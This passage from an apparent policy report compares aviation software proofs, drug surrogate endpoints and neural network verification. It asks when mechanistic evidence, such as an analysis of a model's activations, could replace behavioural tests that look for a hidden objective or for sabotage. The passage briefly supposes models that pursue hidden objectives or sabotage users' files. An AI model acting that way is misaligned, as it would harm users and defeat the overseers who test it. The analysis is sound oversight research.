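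Every proof depends on assumptions, and the manufacturer must list and justify them. The proof that a drone never banks more than 30 degrees, for example, assumed that its sensor readings stayed within normal limits. Under DO-333, the drone's maker would have to justify those limits, perhaps by showing that the hardware discards readings outside them. At Airbus, one proof tool assumes that calculations never produce a number too large for the space available, and another tool, Astrée, checks this.

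Most of these proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the executable. A compiler can introduce faults, so the manufacturer must show that what it proved about the source code also holds for the executable. Airbus at first analysed the compiler's output. It has since adopted CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved that the executable behaves as the source code does. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, doubts that anyone can show this with reasonable confidence for every program a compiler might handle. Moy manages SPARK, a rival toolset for a different programming language, and proposes a check that uses tests. Engineers run the integration tests with the contracts switched on, so the program checks them as it runs. If the compiler has introduced a fault, a contract they have already proved will very probably fail. They then repeat the tests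 with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs. Moy's check gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert but is useful when CompCert isn't available.

### What replaces structural coverage

A proof doesn't run the code, so structural coverage can't measure how thorough the proof is. DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four objectives meant to catch the same kinds of mistake.

Under the first, the manufacturer must show that it has covered each requirement completely. A sound proof does this if its assumptions hold, so the manufacturer's task is to verify those assumptions.

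The second concerns requirements that nobody wrote. The manufacturer must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. In the data-transfer example, the three cases ("busy", "error" and "OK") don't overlap, and together they cover every value of the register. Brown and colleagues say a manufacturer that can't demonstrate completeness must go back to structural coverage. But even a complete set of requirements can be wrong. If the function should report a stalled transfer and nobody thought to require it, the contract will still cover every case. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements.

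Third, the manufacturer must check for unintended data flows, in which an output depends on an input that should not affect it. Airbus compares the flows in the code with the ones its designers specified.

The last objective is to find code that corresponds to no requirement. The manufacturer must do this by review, in which a person reads the source code, or by an analysis that isn't formal. Moy and Ledinot explain that a formal tool would have to find all such code to be sound, but would then raise too many false alarms to be useful.

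In 2011 Joyce was uneasy about this part of the scheme because people didn't commonly use formal methods to look for unintended functionality, and without a good replacement for structural coverage a manufacturer might have to do almost as much testing as before. Airbus has a reasonable answer for its own code. If a contract fixes every output of a function for every input, and the proof succeeds, the function can't do anything else to its results. Someone reading the code then only has to look for unreachable code. This approach needs short functions with complete contracts. No one has written a contract that fixes every output of a language model, and no one can read its weights to look for whatever a proof leaves unchecked.

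A manufacturer also can't mix proof and tests to establish coverage of a single software component, because the drafters concluded that only using one or the other was practical. To comply, Airbus chooses one method for each function and records the choice in a configuration file. Every function must be either proved correct or tested to the applicable level of structural coverage.

### The tests that remain

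Even a manufacturer that proves everything it can must still test the software on the aircraft's own hardware. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain the primary means of verifying the executable. One reason is that each proof covers only a small piece of the program. When Airbus proves something about a function, its proof tool uses stand-ins for any other functions that function calls. If a programmer has misunderstood what one of those other functions does, the proof may not reveal it. Airbus also writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it can't prove that the whole program meets them.

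Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, give another reason to keep testing. A new aircraft usually has new computers, and the huge test campaigns for its software also reveal hardware faults. If the manufacturer cuts those campaigns because it has proved the software correct, it may not find the hardware faults until later. A test can therefore reveal problems it wasn't designed to find. Similarly, the weeks of simulated office work, which testers designed to find sabotage, might reveal that a model deletes files by accident.

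### Qualifying the tools

A proof from a faulty tool is unreliable, so the tool needs evidence of its own. DO-178B distinguished between development tools, which can put errors into the software, and verification tools, which can only fail to find them. Proof tools are verification tools. To qualify one, engineers run it on a set of representative cases and check that it gives the expected results. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus qualified three tools under these rules, including Caveat, its first proof tool. Qualification is a behavioural test, so a proof that replaces tests of the software still relies on tests of the tool.

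DO-330, which RTCA and EUROCAE published alongside DO-178C, now gives the detailed guidance on tool qualification. DO-178C requires more evidence for a verification tool if the manufacturer also uses its output to drop an activity the tool doesn't automate. This is sensible because a fault in the tool would then do more damage.

A tool qualifies only for a particular context, which includes its settings and the computer it runs on. Brahmi and colleagues report that the combinations grew so numerous that Airbus could hardly keep track of them. Airbus's software now checks whether a tool has qualified for the computer and settings in use, and automatically runs the qualification tests if it hasn't.

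NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that few formal tools had gone through qualification when NASA set out to learn whether it was feasible. Between 2014 and 2016, the contractor Rockwell Collins simulated the process for Kind 2, a model checker (a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model of the software). NASA also paid Kestrel Technology for a parallel study of two other tools. Both studies were exercises, and no authority had to decide whether to accept the results.

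### What Airbus and Dassault-Aviation found

Airbus began using proofs about single functions, which it calls unit proofs, in 2002. These proofs have replaced some unit tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract that states what a function must do. A programmer then writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that it satisfies the contract. The earlier tool, Caveat, needed a lot of human help. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes a collaboration to automate its successor, Frama-C/WP.

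The most detailed figures come from Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*. Airbus had used its new process for two years, with about 60 developers working on three products. The products contained 3,315 functions in the programming language C, and Airbus proved 98.5% of them. Engineers had to supply extra information about loops for 10% of the functions and finish some of the proofs by hand for 2.3%. Airbus tested the remaining C functions, along with 230 routines in assembly language, which the proof tool can't handle. Overall, it proved about 92% of the C and assembly routines combined.

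The authority accepted Airbus's plans for developing and verifying the software, but the process had problems. Developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract. A contract written to match existing code may copy its mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them. Some developers also split the software into too many small pieces, and turning informal requirements into formal designs took more rework than Airbus had expected. Airbus planned stricter checks and better training.

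Savings are harder to establish. In 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of Airbus's software development costs, and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues admitted that it hadn't reached this target. They expected to save 50% on the first two projects but had no definite measurements. A year later, they reported that the expected benefits had appeared and that projects were on schedule. All these accounts come from Airbus staff and their collaborators, and none includes a count of the faults that unit tests would have caught but the proofs missed.

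Airbus also analyses executables directly. One tool, aiT, uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on how long each task can take. Another calculates the most memory that a task's stack (its working storage) can use. Both err on the high side, which is safe, whereas timing the software during tests can give too low a figure because an untested input might take longer. Brown and colleagues list both properties among those for which formal methods can replace tests, but Moy and Ledinot say that Airbus doesn't regard these analyses as an alternative to testing. Hervé Delseny of Airbus is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Airbus does get credit for the analyses, but that doesn't show that they replace tests, because a formal analysis can also earn credit by replacing manual work.

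Dassault Aviation experimentally applied formal verification to flight control software for its Falcon business jets. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs couldn't violate a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the range of a number. Each unit of software had roughly 50,000 lines. Dassault proved about 85% of the assertions by calculating the range of values each variable could take, and used a theorem prover for the rest.

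A specialist took about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved about a month of work on each release. The first release therefore brought no net gain, but ten would save about nine months. Moy and Ledinot present this as formal verification replacing robustness tests, but they also explain that Dassault had never run those tests, because designing them was costly and the results would have been inconclusive. Engineers had been checking the assertions by hand. Dassault's experience is therefore good evidence that a proof can replace a tedious human analysis, but is little help in judging whether it can replace a test.

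Other companies were slow to follow. Moy wrote in February 2017, five years after DO-333 was adopted, that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and blamed a lack of consensus on how to apply it. NASA had already seen the need for more guidance in 2012 and commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins led the study, which NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* summarises.

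Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (the technique that proved most of Dassault's assertions) to the same example, a flight guidance system with two channels. For each method, they showed what evidence a manufacturer could submit and which objectives it would meet. Model checking suits the part of such a system that decides which mode is active. An engineer might use it to prove that two conflicting modes are never active together. Cofer and Miller didn't attempt a complete certification, so their studies show what an application could contain, but not that an authority would accept it.

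### Do assurance levels make software safe?

Critics of DO-178C object that it certifies the process used to develop software. A manufacturer that meets all the level A objectives has shown that it worked carefully, but no one has established how often level A software fails, or whether it fails less often than level B software. DO-178B, the previous version, warned against inferring a failure rate from a software level. If the value of the original tests is unknown, an authority that lets a proof replace them is replacing one method of unknown value with another.

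Souyris and colleagues accept part of this. They explain that DO-178B emphasised process mainly because older verification techniques couldn't prove the absence of errors. A proof is evidence about the product itself, so using more proofs should reduce the dependence on process. For now this works only for parts of a program, because there is no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements.

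The safety record, which is the usual reply to the critics, shows that the whole system of aviation safety works well, but not how much the assurance levels contribute. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no one had died because of faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. That claim leaves out deaths caused by faulty requirements, such as those in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes a few years later. Moy and Ledinot also say that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements. The record also reflects the work of pilots, backup systems and maintenance crews, and there is no comparable fleet whose makers ignored DO-178B. Even a billion flight hours without such an accident would only put the rate below about 3 per billion hours, by the 3/n rule.

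The objection is weaker against DO-333 than against DO-178C as a whole. A unit test checks whether a function meets its low-level requirements for some inputs, while a unit proof checks this for all inputs. An authority can therefore conclude that the proof is at least as good for this purpose without knowing how good the test was. The further objectives deal with what else the test might have found. Someone reviewing an AI system can't reason this way about the search for a hidden objective, because the developer's analysis of activations doesn't cover all inputs.

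### Questions to carry over to AI

A reviewer could ask the following questions of any developer who wants to skip a behavioural test. Each comes from something that made it acceptable in aviation to let a proof replace a test.

1. Did someone write down the requirement before collecting the evidence, precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on whether the evidence meets it? "The model has no hidden objective" fails until the developer specifies what would count as one.
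2. Can the method report that a fault is absent when it is present? A sound proof method can't. A probe can, so the reviewer would need a measured rate of misses, which is already a lower standard than aviation's.
3. Has the developer listed its assumptions, and has someone checked each of them? One assumption behind the analysis of activations is that a hidden objective would leave a trace that the method can read.
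4. Does the finding still hold for the system that customers will use? Further training or compression of the weights can undo a finding, much as a faulty compiler can undo a proof.
5. What else might the skipped test have found, and what will look for it now?
6. Has anyone tried the tool on cases with known answers, in conditions close to those of the request? Success on a small model, for instance, wouldn't qualify it for a much larger one.
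7. Which tests of the complete system will the developer still run?
8. Did the reviewer agree to the method before seeing the result? Airbus submitted its verification plans to the authority, which makes it harder to try several methods and report the one that worked.

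## What drug regulators learned from accepting mechanism in place of outcomes

Airbus's proofs work because its engineers wrote the software and can specify what each function should do. Nobody designed the human body, and pharmacologists often understand only part of how a drug acts on it, so their position is closer to that of someone studying a neural network. Even so, drug regulators sometimes accept evidence about mechanism in place of evidence about patients' health, and they have done so long enough for some of these substitutions to have failed.

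### What it takes to validate a surrogate

Ideally, a drug trial measures an outcome that matters to patients, such as how long they live. This can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, calls for two kinds of support. First, patients with worse values on the surrogate should have worse outcomes. Second, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. In one of its examples, a team justified using pulse wave velocity, a measure of artery stiffness, because it correlates with heart disease and death. This correlation provides only the first kind of support. Another team provided the second kind for systolic blood pressure,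 because a meta-analysis of randomised trials had linked treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on heart disease and deaths.

A surrogate and an outcome may be correlated among patients because they share a cause, so correlation isn't enough to validate the surrogate. Suppose damaged heart muscle causes both extra heartbeats and sudden death. Counting extra beats would then help a doctor predict who will die, but a drug that stopped the beats without repairing the muscle would save nobody. For the same reason, *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns against using an AI model's predictions as a surrogate merely because the model predicts patients' outcomes well.

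In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Researchers fit a regression of the outcome on the treatment, add the surrogate, and check whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero. If it does, the surrogate seems to account for the whole effect. But Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's conditions in every trial and still be no use for predicting whether the next treatment will help. For instance, each point of improvement in the surrogate might lengthen life by a month in one trial and shorten it by a month in another. The surrogate would account for the whole effect in both trials, but a doctor who knew only that a new drug improved the surrogate couldn't tell whether the drug would lengthen or shorten lives.

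Statisticians therefore collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, work out each treatment's effect on each, and correlate the two sets of effects. Germany's institute for health-care quality treats a correlation of 0.7 or less as weak and 0.85 or more as strong, according to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate explains, so even 0.85 leaves 28% unexplained.

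Small trials make a surrogate look worse than it is, because chance errors blur both sets of effects. Schultzberg gives the relationship as

observed R² ≈ κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

where each κ is the share of the variation in the measured effects that is real. If the true R² is 0.6, and κ is 0.8 for the surrogate and 0.5 for the outcome, researchers will see an R² of only about 0.24. They can correct for this if they know how imprecise each trial was.

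*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a framework that ranks three kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Biological plausibility, the argument that the surrogate lies on the path from disease to outcome, ranks lowest. Correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients ranks second, and evidence from treatment effects across randomised trials ranks highest.

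### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed the drugs hoping to prevent deaths. But *Preliminary report* (1989), which describes a trial of such drugs, notes that nobody knew whether the treatment reduced the risk.

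The investigators recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first checked that encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed each patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. For encainide, 432 patients received the drug and 425 the placebo. For flecainide, the numbers were 323 and 318. The investigators stopped both drugs early because too many of the treated patients were dying. The deaths over an average of ten months were as follows.

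| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Other heart problems | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch reports the same totals, which amount to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap in arrhythmia deaths this large would occur by chance in roughly 1 in 2,500 trials.

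This result counts strongly against relying on mechanism, because the investigators had confirmed the mechanism in each patient before the comparison began. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they also had another effect that killed people. Less serious problems would not have revealed the danger, since fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias and the need for a pacemaker were about as common with the drugs as with the placebo. Someone who had checked the surrogate and the obvious side effects, but hadn't counted deaths, would have concluded that the drugs were working safely.

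The investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes them to scarring and poor blood supply in the hearts of patients who had recently had heart attacks. It also argues that guideline writers extended the warning too broadly, to a whole class of drugs and to patients with other kinds of heart disease, without data on either. Fewer than two in five of the trial's patients had received a bypass or had a blocked artery reopened, so the result may not apply to patients today. Evidence about outcomes can therefore also mislead if people apply it to patients unlike those in the trial.

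### Biowaivers

Regulators have had more success with biowaivers, which excuse some manufacturers from testing a new version of a tablet in people. Normally, the maker of a generic drug gives its own tablet and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. The peak concentration and total exposure must be close enough to those of the original that the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies between 80% and 125%.

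For some drugs, a laboratory test can replace this study. Once two tablets of the same drug have dissolved, the gut contains the same molecule in both cases. Blood levels should differ only if one tablet dissolves more slowly or contains an inactive ingredient that affects absorption. In M9, a 2019 guideline agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation, regulators used this reasoning to set limits that a manufacturer can check.

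The highest single dose must dissolve in 250 millilitres of fluid, about a glass of water, at every level of acidity from that of the stomach to that of the small intestine. If the body absorbs at least 85% of the drug, both tablets must release at least 85% of it within 30 minutes. When either tablet takes longer than 15 minutes, the manufacturer must also show that the two release it at a similar rate, using the score

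f2 = 50 × log10(100 / √(1 + D))

where D is the average squared difference between the two dissolution curves, in percentage points. Identical curves score 100, and the pass mark is 50, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 points throughout. If the body absorbs the drug less completely, both tablets must reach 85% within 15 minutes, and their inactive ingredients must be nearly the same, because a small change could affect absorption more. Drugs for which a slightly wrong dose is dangerous don't qualify.

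This substitution is safe for several reasons. The manufacturer claims only that its tablet delivers the drug as the original does, and earlier clinical trials have shown what the drug does to patients. The path from tablet to bloodstream is short, and scientists know the main ways two tablets could differ along it. The manufacturer tests the actual product against limits that regulators set beforehand, and the rules exclude the drugs for which a mistake would be most harmful. None of this was true of the arrhythmia drugs. Their path ran from a change in heartbeat to a death months later, and nobody had listed the other ways the drugs might affect survival.

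### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, even if nobody has validated it. In return, the company must run further trials to confirm the benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* calls the timely completion of those trials a fundamental condition of the scheme. Some patients with advanced cancer would accept an unproven drug rather than wait, but many want to be sure a treatment will help them live longer.

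The confirmatory trials have often been disappointing. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2024 the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been taken off the label or the market, and 7 were unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA must have converted at least nine without such evidence, so conversion alone doesn't show that the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit to patients.

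Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial reported in 2019 found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. By then, Congress had authorized the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

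Gene therapies now go through the same process. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* found that six of the eight gene therapies with accelerated approval in its sample relied on biomarkers or tumour response. In Europe, clinical outcomes supported seven of eleven conditional approvals, though the two samples are small and contain different products.

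### The plausible mechanism pathway

Some diseases have too few patients for an ordinary trial. In 2025 doctors gave a newborn a gene-editing therapy made for that child alone, to treat carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, which causes ammonia to build up in the blood. Prasad and Makary used the case in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025) to propose a route to approval for such treatments (AABB, *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, 2025). Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad led its centre for biological products.

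In February 2026, the FDA published a non-binding draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. Under it, developers must identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that their therapy acts on it or close to it. They must know how the disease progresses without treatment, and confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit. They must also show that patients improved. For regular approval, improvement in a biomarker counts only if researchers have established that the biomarker predicts clinical benefit.

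The name therefore suggests a bigger substitution than the FDA has proposed. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the legal standard hasn't changed. A developer still needs at least one adequate, well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. However, the first study in humans may now be enough, and researchers may compare patients with records of the untreated disease instead of a control group.

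Once the FDA has approved an editing therapy for some mutations in a gene, the developer may be able to add versions for other mutations based on a well-supported mechanism, without treating any patients who have those mutations. This is similar to a biowaiver, since the new version differs in a known way from a product already tried in people. But an edit at a new site could have unintended effects elsewhere in the genome, so the comparison is less secure than one between two tablets of the same drug. In October 2026 the agency went further and proposed an approval framework for gene therapies that serve different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*).

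The FDA expects to require substantial follow-up, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Developers would collect more safety data after approval because the first studies are small. They would also track whether the treatment keeps working if there is reason to think its effect might fade. The draft gives little detail on how this would work. OncoDaily's *FDA’s New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway” Marks a Major Turning Point* lists the harms to monitor under the 2025 proposal, including edits in the wrong place, immune reactions, effects on a child's development and complications that appear years later.

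The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE), whose members study drugs in wide use, made the criticism closest to the lesson of the arrhythmia trial. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2026) asked the agency to warn developers that hitting the target, or having a plausible mechanism, isn't interpretable confirmatory evidence by itself. It also objected that the draft sets no limit on extending results from one mutation to another, and suggested requiring more evidence as the differences grow.

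In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for diseases with one or a few patients. FDA officials have said publicly that it could also apply to common diseases, where trials are usually feasible, and Fernandez Lynch and Joffe fear that this would lower standards. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports the opposite complaint from patient groups. Many rare diseases have little data on their natural course, so a strict requirement for such data could exclude the patients for whom the FDA designed the framework.

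Makary and Prasad also announced in February 2026 that the default for all new drugs would be one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. Arnold & Porter notes that they would still consider requiring two trials if a drug's mechanism was unclear or the trial measured a surrogate outcome. So even regulators this enthusiastic about mechanism would usually still require one trial of a drug they understand well.

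### Do causal claims need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers of science Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that researchers need both evidence that a cause makes a difference to an effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them to establish a causal claim in the health sciences. A correlation alone may reflect a hidden common cause. Even a real mechanism may have too weak an effect to matter, or something else may cancel it out.

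Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objected in 2011 that good comparative trials can be enough. Doctors had strong grounds for using aspirin and general anaesthetics long before anyone could explain how they worked. Phyllis Illari has defended a version of the thesis in which one well-run trial can supply both kinds of evidence, because ruling out bias and common causes gives us reason to think some mechanism exists. Her version answers Howick's examples, but it also makes the mechanism requirement much easier to meet.

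The dispute is mostly about whether trials need support from mechanisms, so neither side gives much support for dropping trials. Howick does accept some reasoning from mechanism, if there are no serious gaps in what is known about the causal chain and the reasoner has considered what else might affect the result. Biowaivers come close to meeting that standard. *Do the math*, which supports the FDA's framework, similarly argues that a plausible mechanism shows that a biological explanation makes sense, but that researchers still need methods for establishing that the treatment caused the improvement.

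### Conditions for relying on mechanism

Mechanistic evidence has worked best in medicine when it shows that a new product is equivalent to one already tested in people, and the differences between the two are few and measurable. It has worked much worse when regulators have had to infer from a change in one step of a mechanism that a distant outcome would improve. An applicant without a tested product for comparison should therefore have to show that its substitute for outcome evidence has predicted the outcome in earlier, similar cases.

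Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this requirement to AI products. If a team wants to skip a live experiment because a new version of its chatbot scored better on offline tests, Schultzberg argues that it needs a record of past changes in which gains on the tests predicted gains with real users. In 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy, this relationship was so weak that the proposed decision rule required a live experiment for every change. The method's strongest assumption is that the past changes resemble the new one. A developer who offers an analysis of a model's activations in place of a behavioural test would need a similar record from earlier models that had undergone both.

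Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also draws on medicine's experience with surrogates, but concludes that reviewers will have to rely on evidence other than tests for very rare harms, because a clean test record reveals little about them. But reviewers also have the fewest past cases of these harms to show that the other evidence predicts anything.

Finally, someone has to keep measuring the outcome even after a substitute replaces it. Schultzberg points out that when a team stops running live experiments on changes that score well, it can no longer tell whether high scores still lead to better results. The team can fix this by running the experiment on a random sample of those changes. Similarly, a regulator that waived the same test for 20 AI models could run it on three of them, chosen at random. It would need the power to withdraw the other waivers if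 one of the three failed.

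## Checking a formal proof about a neural network

Pharmacologists often have to guess at part of a drug's mechanism, but someone who has a neural network's weights can write down exactly what it computes, even if nobody can explain why those weights work. A network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it, and a developer could offer such a proof in place of a behavioural test.

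The claim in such a proof is usually that, for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For the drone that must never bank more than 30 degrees, X contains every combination of sensor readings within their normal limits, and Y contains every command to bank by 30 degrees or less. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the claim is true for all of X, including inputs that no tester would have tried. The verifier may also run out of time without settling the claim.

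### Proving a property by hand

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the developer claims that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method carries the limits on x through the network one step at a time. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Adding them puts y between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove the claim. These limits are correct but too loose, because the calculation ignores that a is positive only when x is positive, and b only when x is negative.

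A verifier can recover this fact by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then a equals x and b is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and b equals −x, so y is again between 0 and 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is true.

Each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them could need as many as 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every network. In practice, a verifier can often avoid checking the on and off cases separately for most ReLUs. In their experiments, once their verifier, Reluplex, had split about 10% of the ReLUs into separate cases, the tighter limits on the network's values often determined whether the rest were on or off.

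Newer verifiers also start from better limits, using a straight line that never falls below the ReLU instead of a fixed number. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, the x cancels and y is at most 1, without any splitting.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers worried might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could do the same job in less than 3 megabytes.

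Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory between the sampled points. The main results were as follows.

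| Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | True for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | True for all | 11 hours |
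| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved three more properties of single networks, the slowest of them in 50 hours.

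The 35 failures in the second row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The failure in the last row was real, because the verifier had found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

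### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on the same benchmarks and similarly priced hardware. The benchmarks included 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each pair. Three tools settled every pair, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. Checks that took Reluplex hours can now be done in seconds.

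The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the network's properties. These were robustness properties, which hold if the network gives the same answer when someone changes the picture slightly. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. The competition's vision transformers, which are small relatives of the networks behind language models, had only about 70,000 parameters. The task was to prove that the label stays the same when every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 cases. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed any cases that a simple method could prove, so the remaining ones were hard.

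Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 cases. The same team had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would expose few false proofs. ACT lost marks on other benchmarks for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The networks in the competition were all far smaller than commercial language models, which have billions of parameters, and none of the properties resembled the absence of a hidden objective.

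Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But they usually don't know the correct answer, so they accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if every other tool misses the fault too. Two benchmarks help expose false proofs. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks, and the other contains counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. Across the regular track, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A reviewer should ask for a verifier's record on cases with known answers, which is the nearest equivalent to tool qualification in aviation.

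### Does the property capture the harm?

Proving that ACAS Xu never issues "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss it. The network could advise a turn in the wrong direction or advise it too late. To rule out a collision, an engineer also needs equations for how the aircraft move. The proof must cover the whole loop, in which the network turns the aircraft and the aircraft's new position becomes the network's next input. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. VNN-COMP mostly concerns the network by itself, but *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, by Sasaki and colleagues, reports on a separate competition for proofs about the whole loop.

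Robustness proofs can be even further from the harm. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, noted that most work on verifying networks concerned small changes to images, but a network that labelled every picture "cat" would be perfectly robust to such changes. Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, deliberately call what verifiers prove "properties" instead of "specifications". Airbus's contract for its data-transfer function was a specification that fixed the output for every input, while a typical property of a network rules out only one kind of mistake.

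For the hidden-objective request, nobody knows how to write down the set Y. Whether deleting a file is sabotage or tidying up depends on what the file was and what the user wanted. A developer could prove that the model never issues a particular delete command, but a model with a hidden objective would have many other ways to do damage. The reviewer should ask what harm could still happen if the property were true, especially since a developer might deliberately choose a property that is easy to prove.

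### Does the input set cover actual use?

A robustness proof covers a small region around one picture. Proofs for 200 pictures cover 200 small regions, and the next picture a customer uploads will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The proofs may still be good evidence about similar pictures, but only in the way that 200 test results would be.

Networks with few inputs are easier to cover. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of controllers with two to six inputs and requires a safety property to hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 cases.

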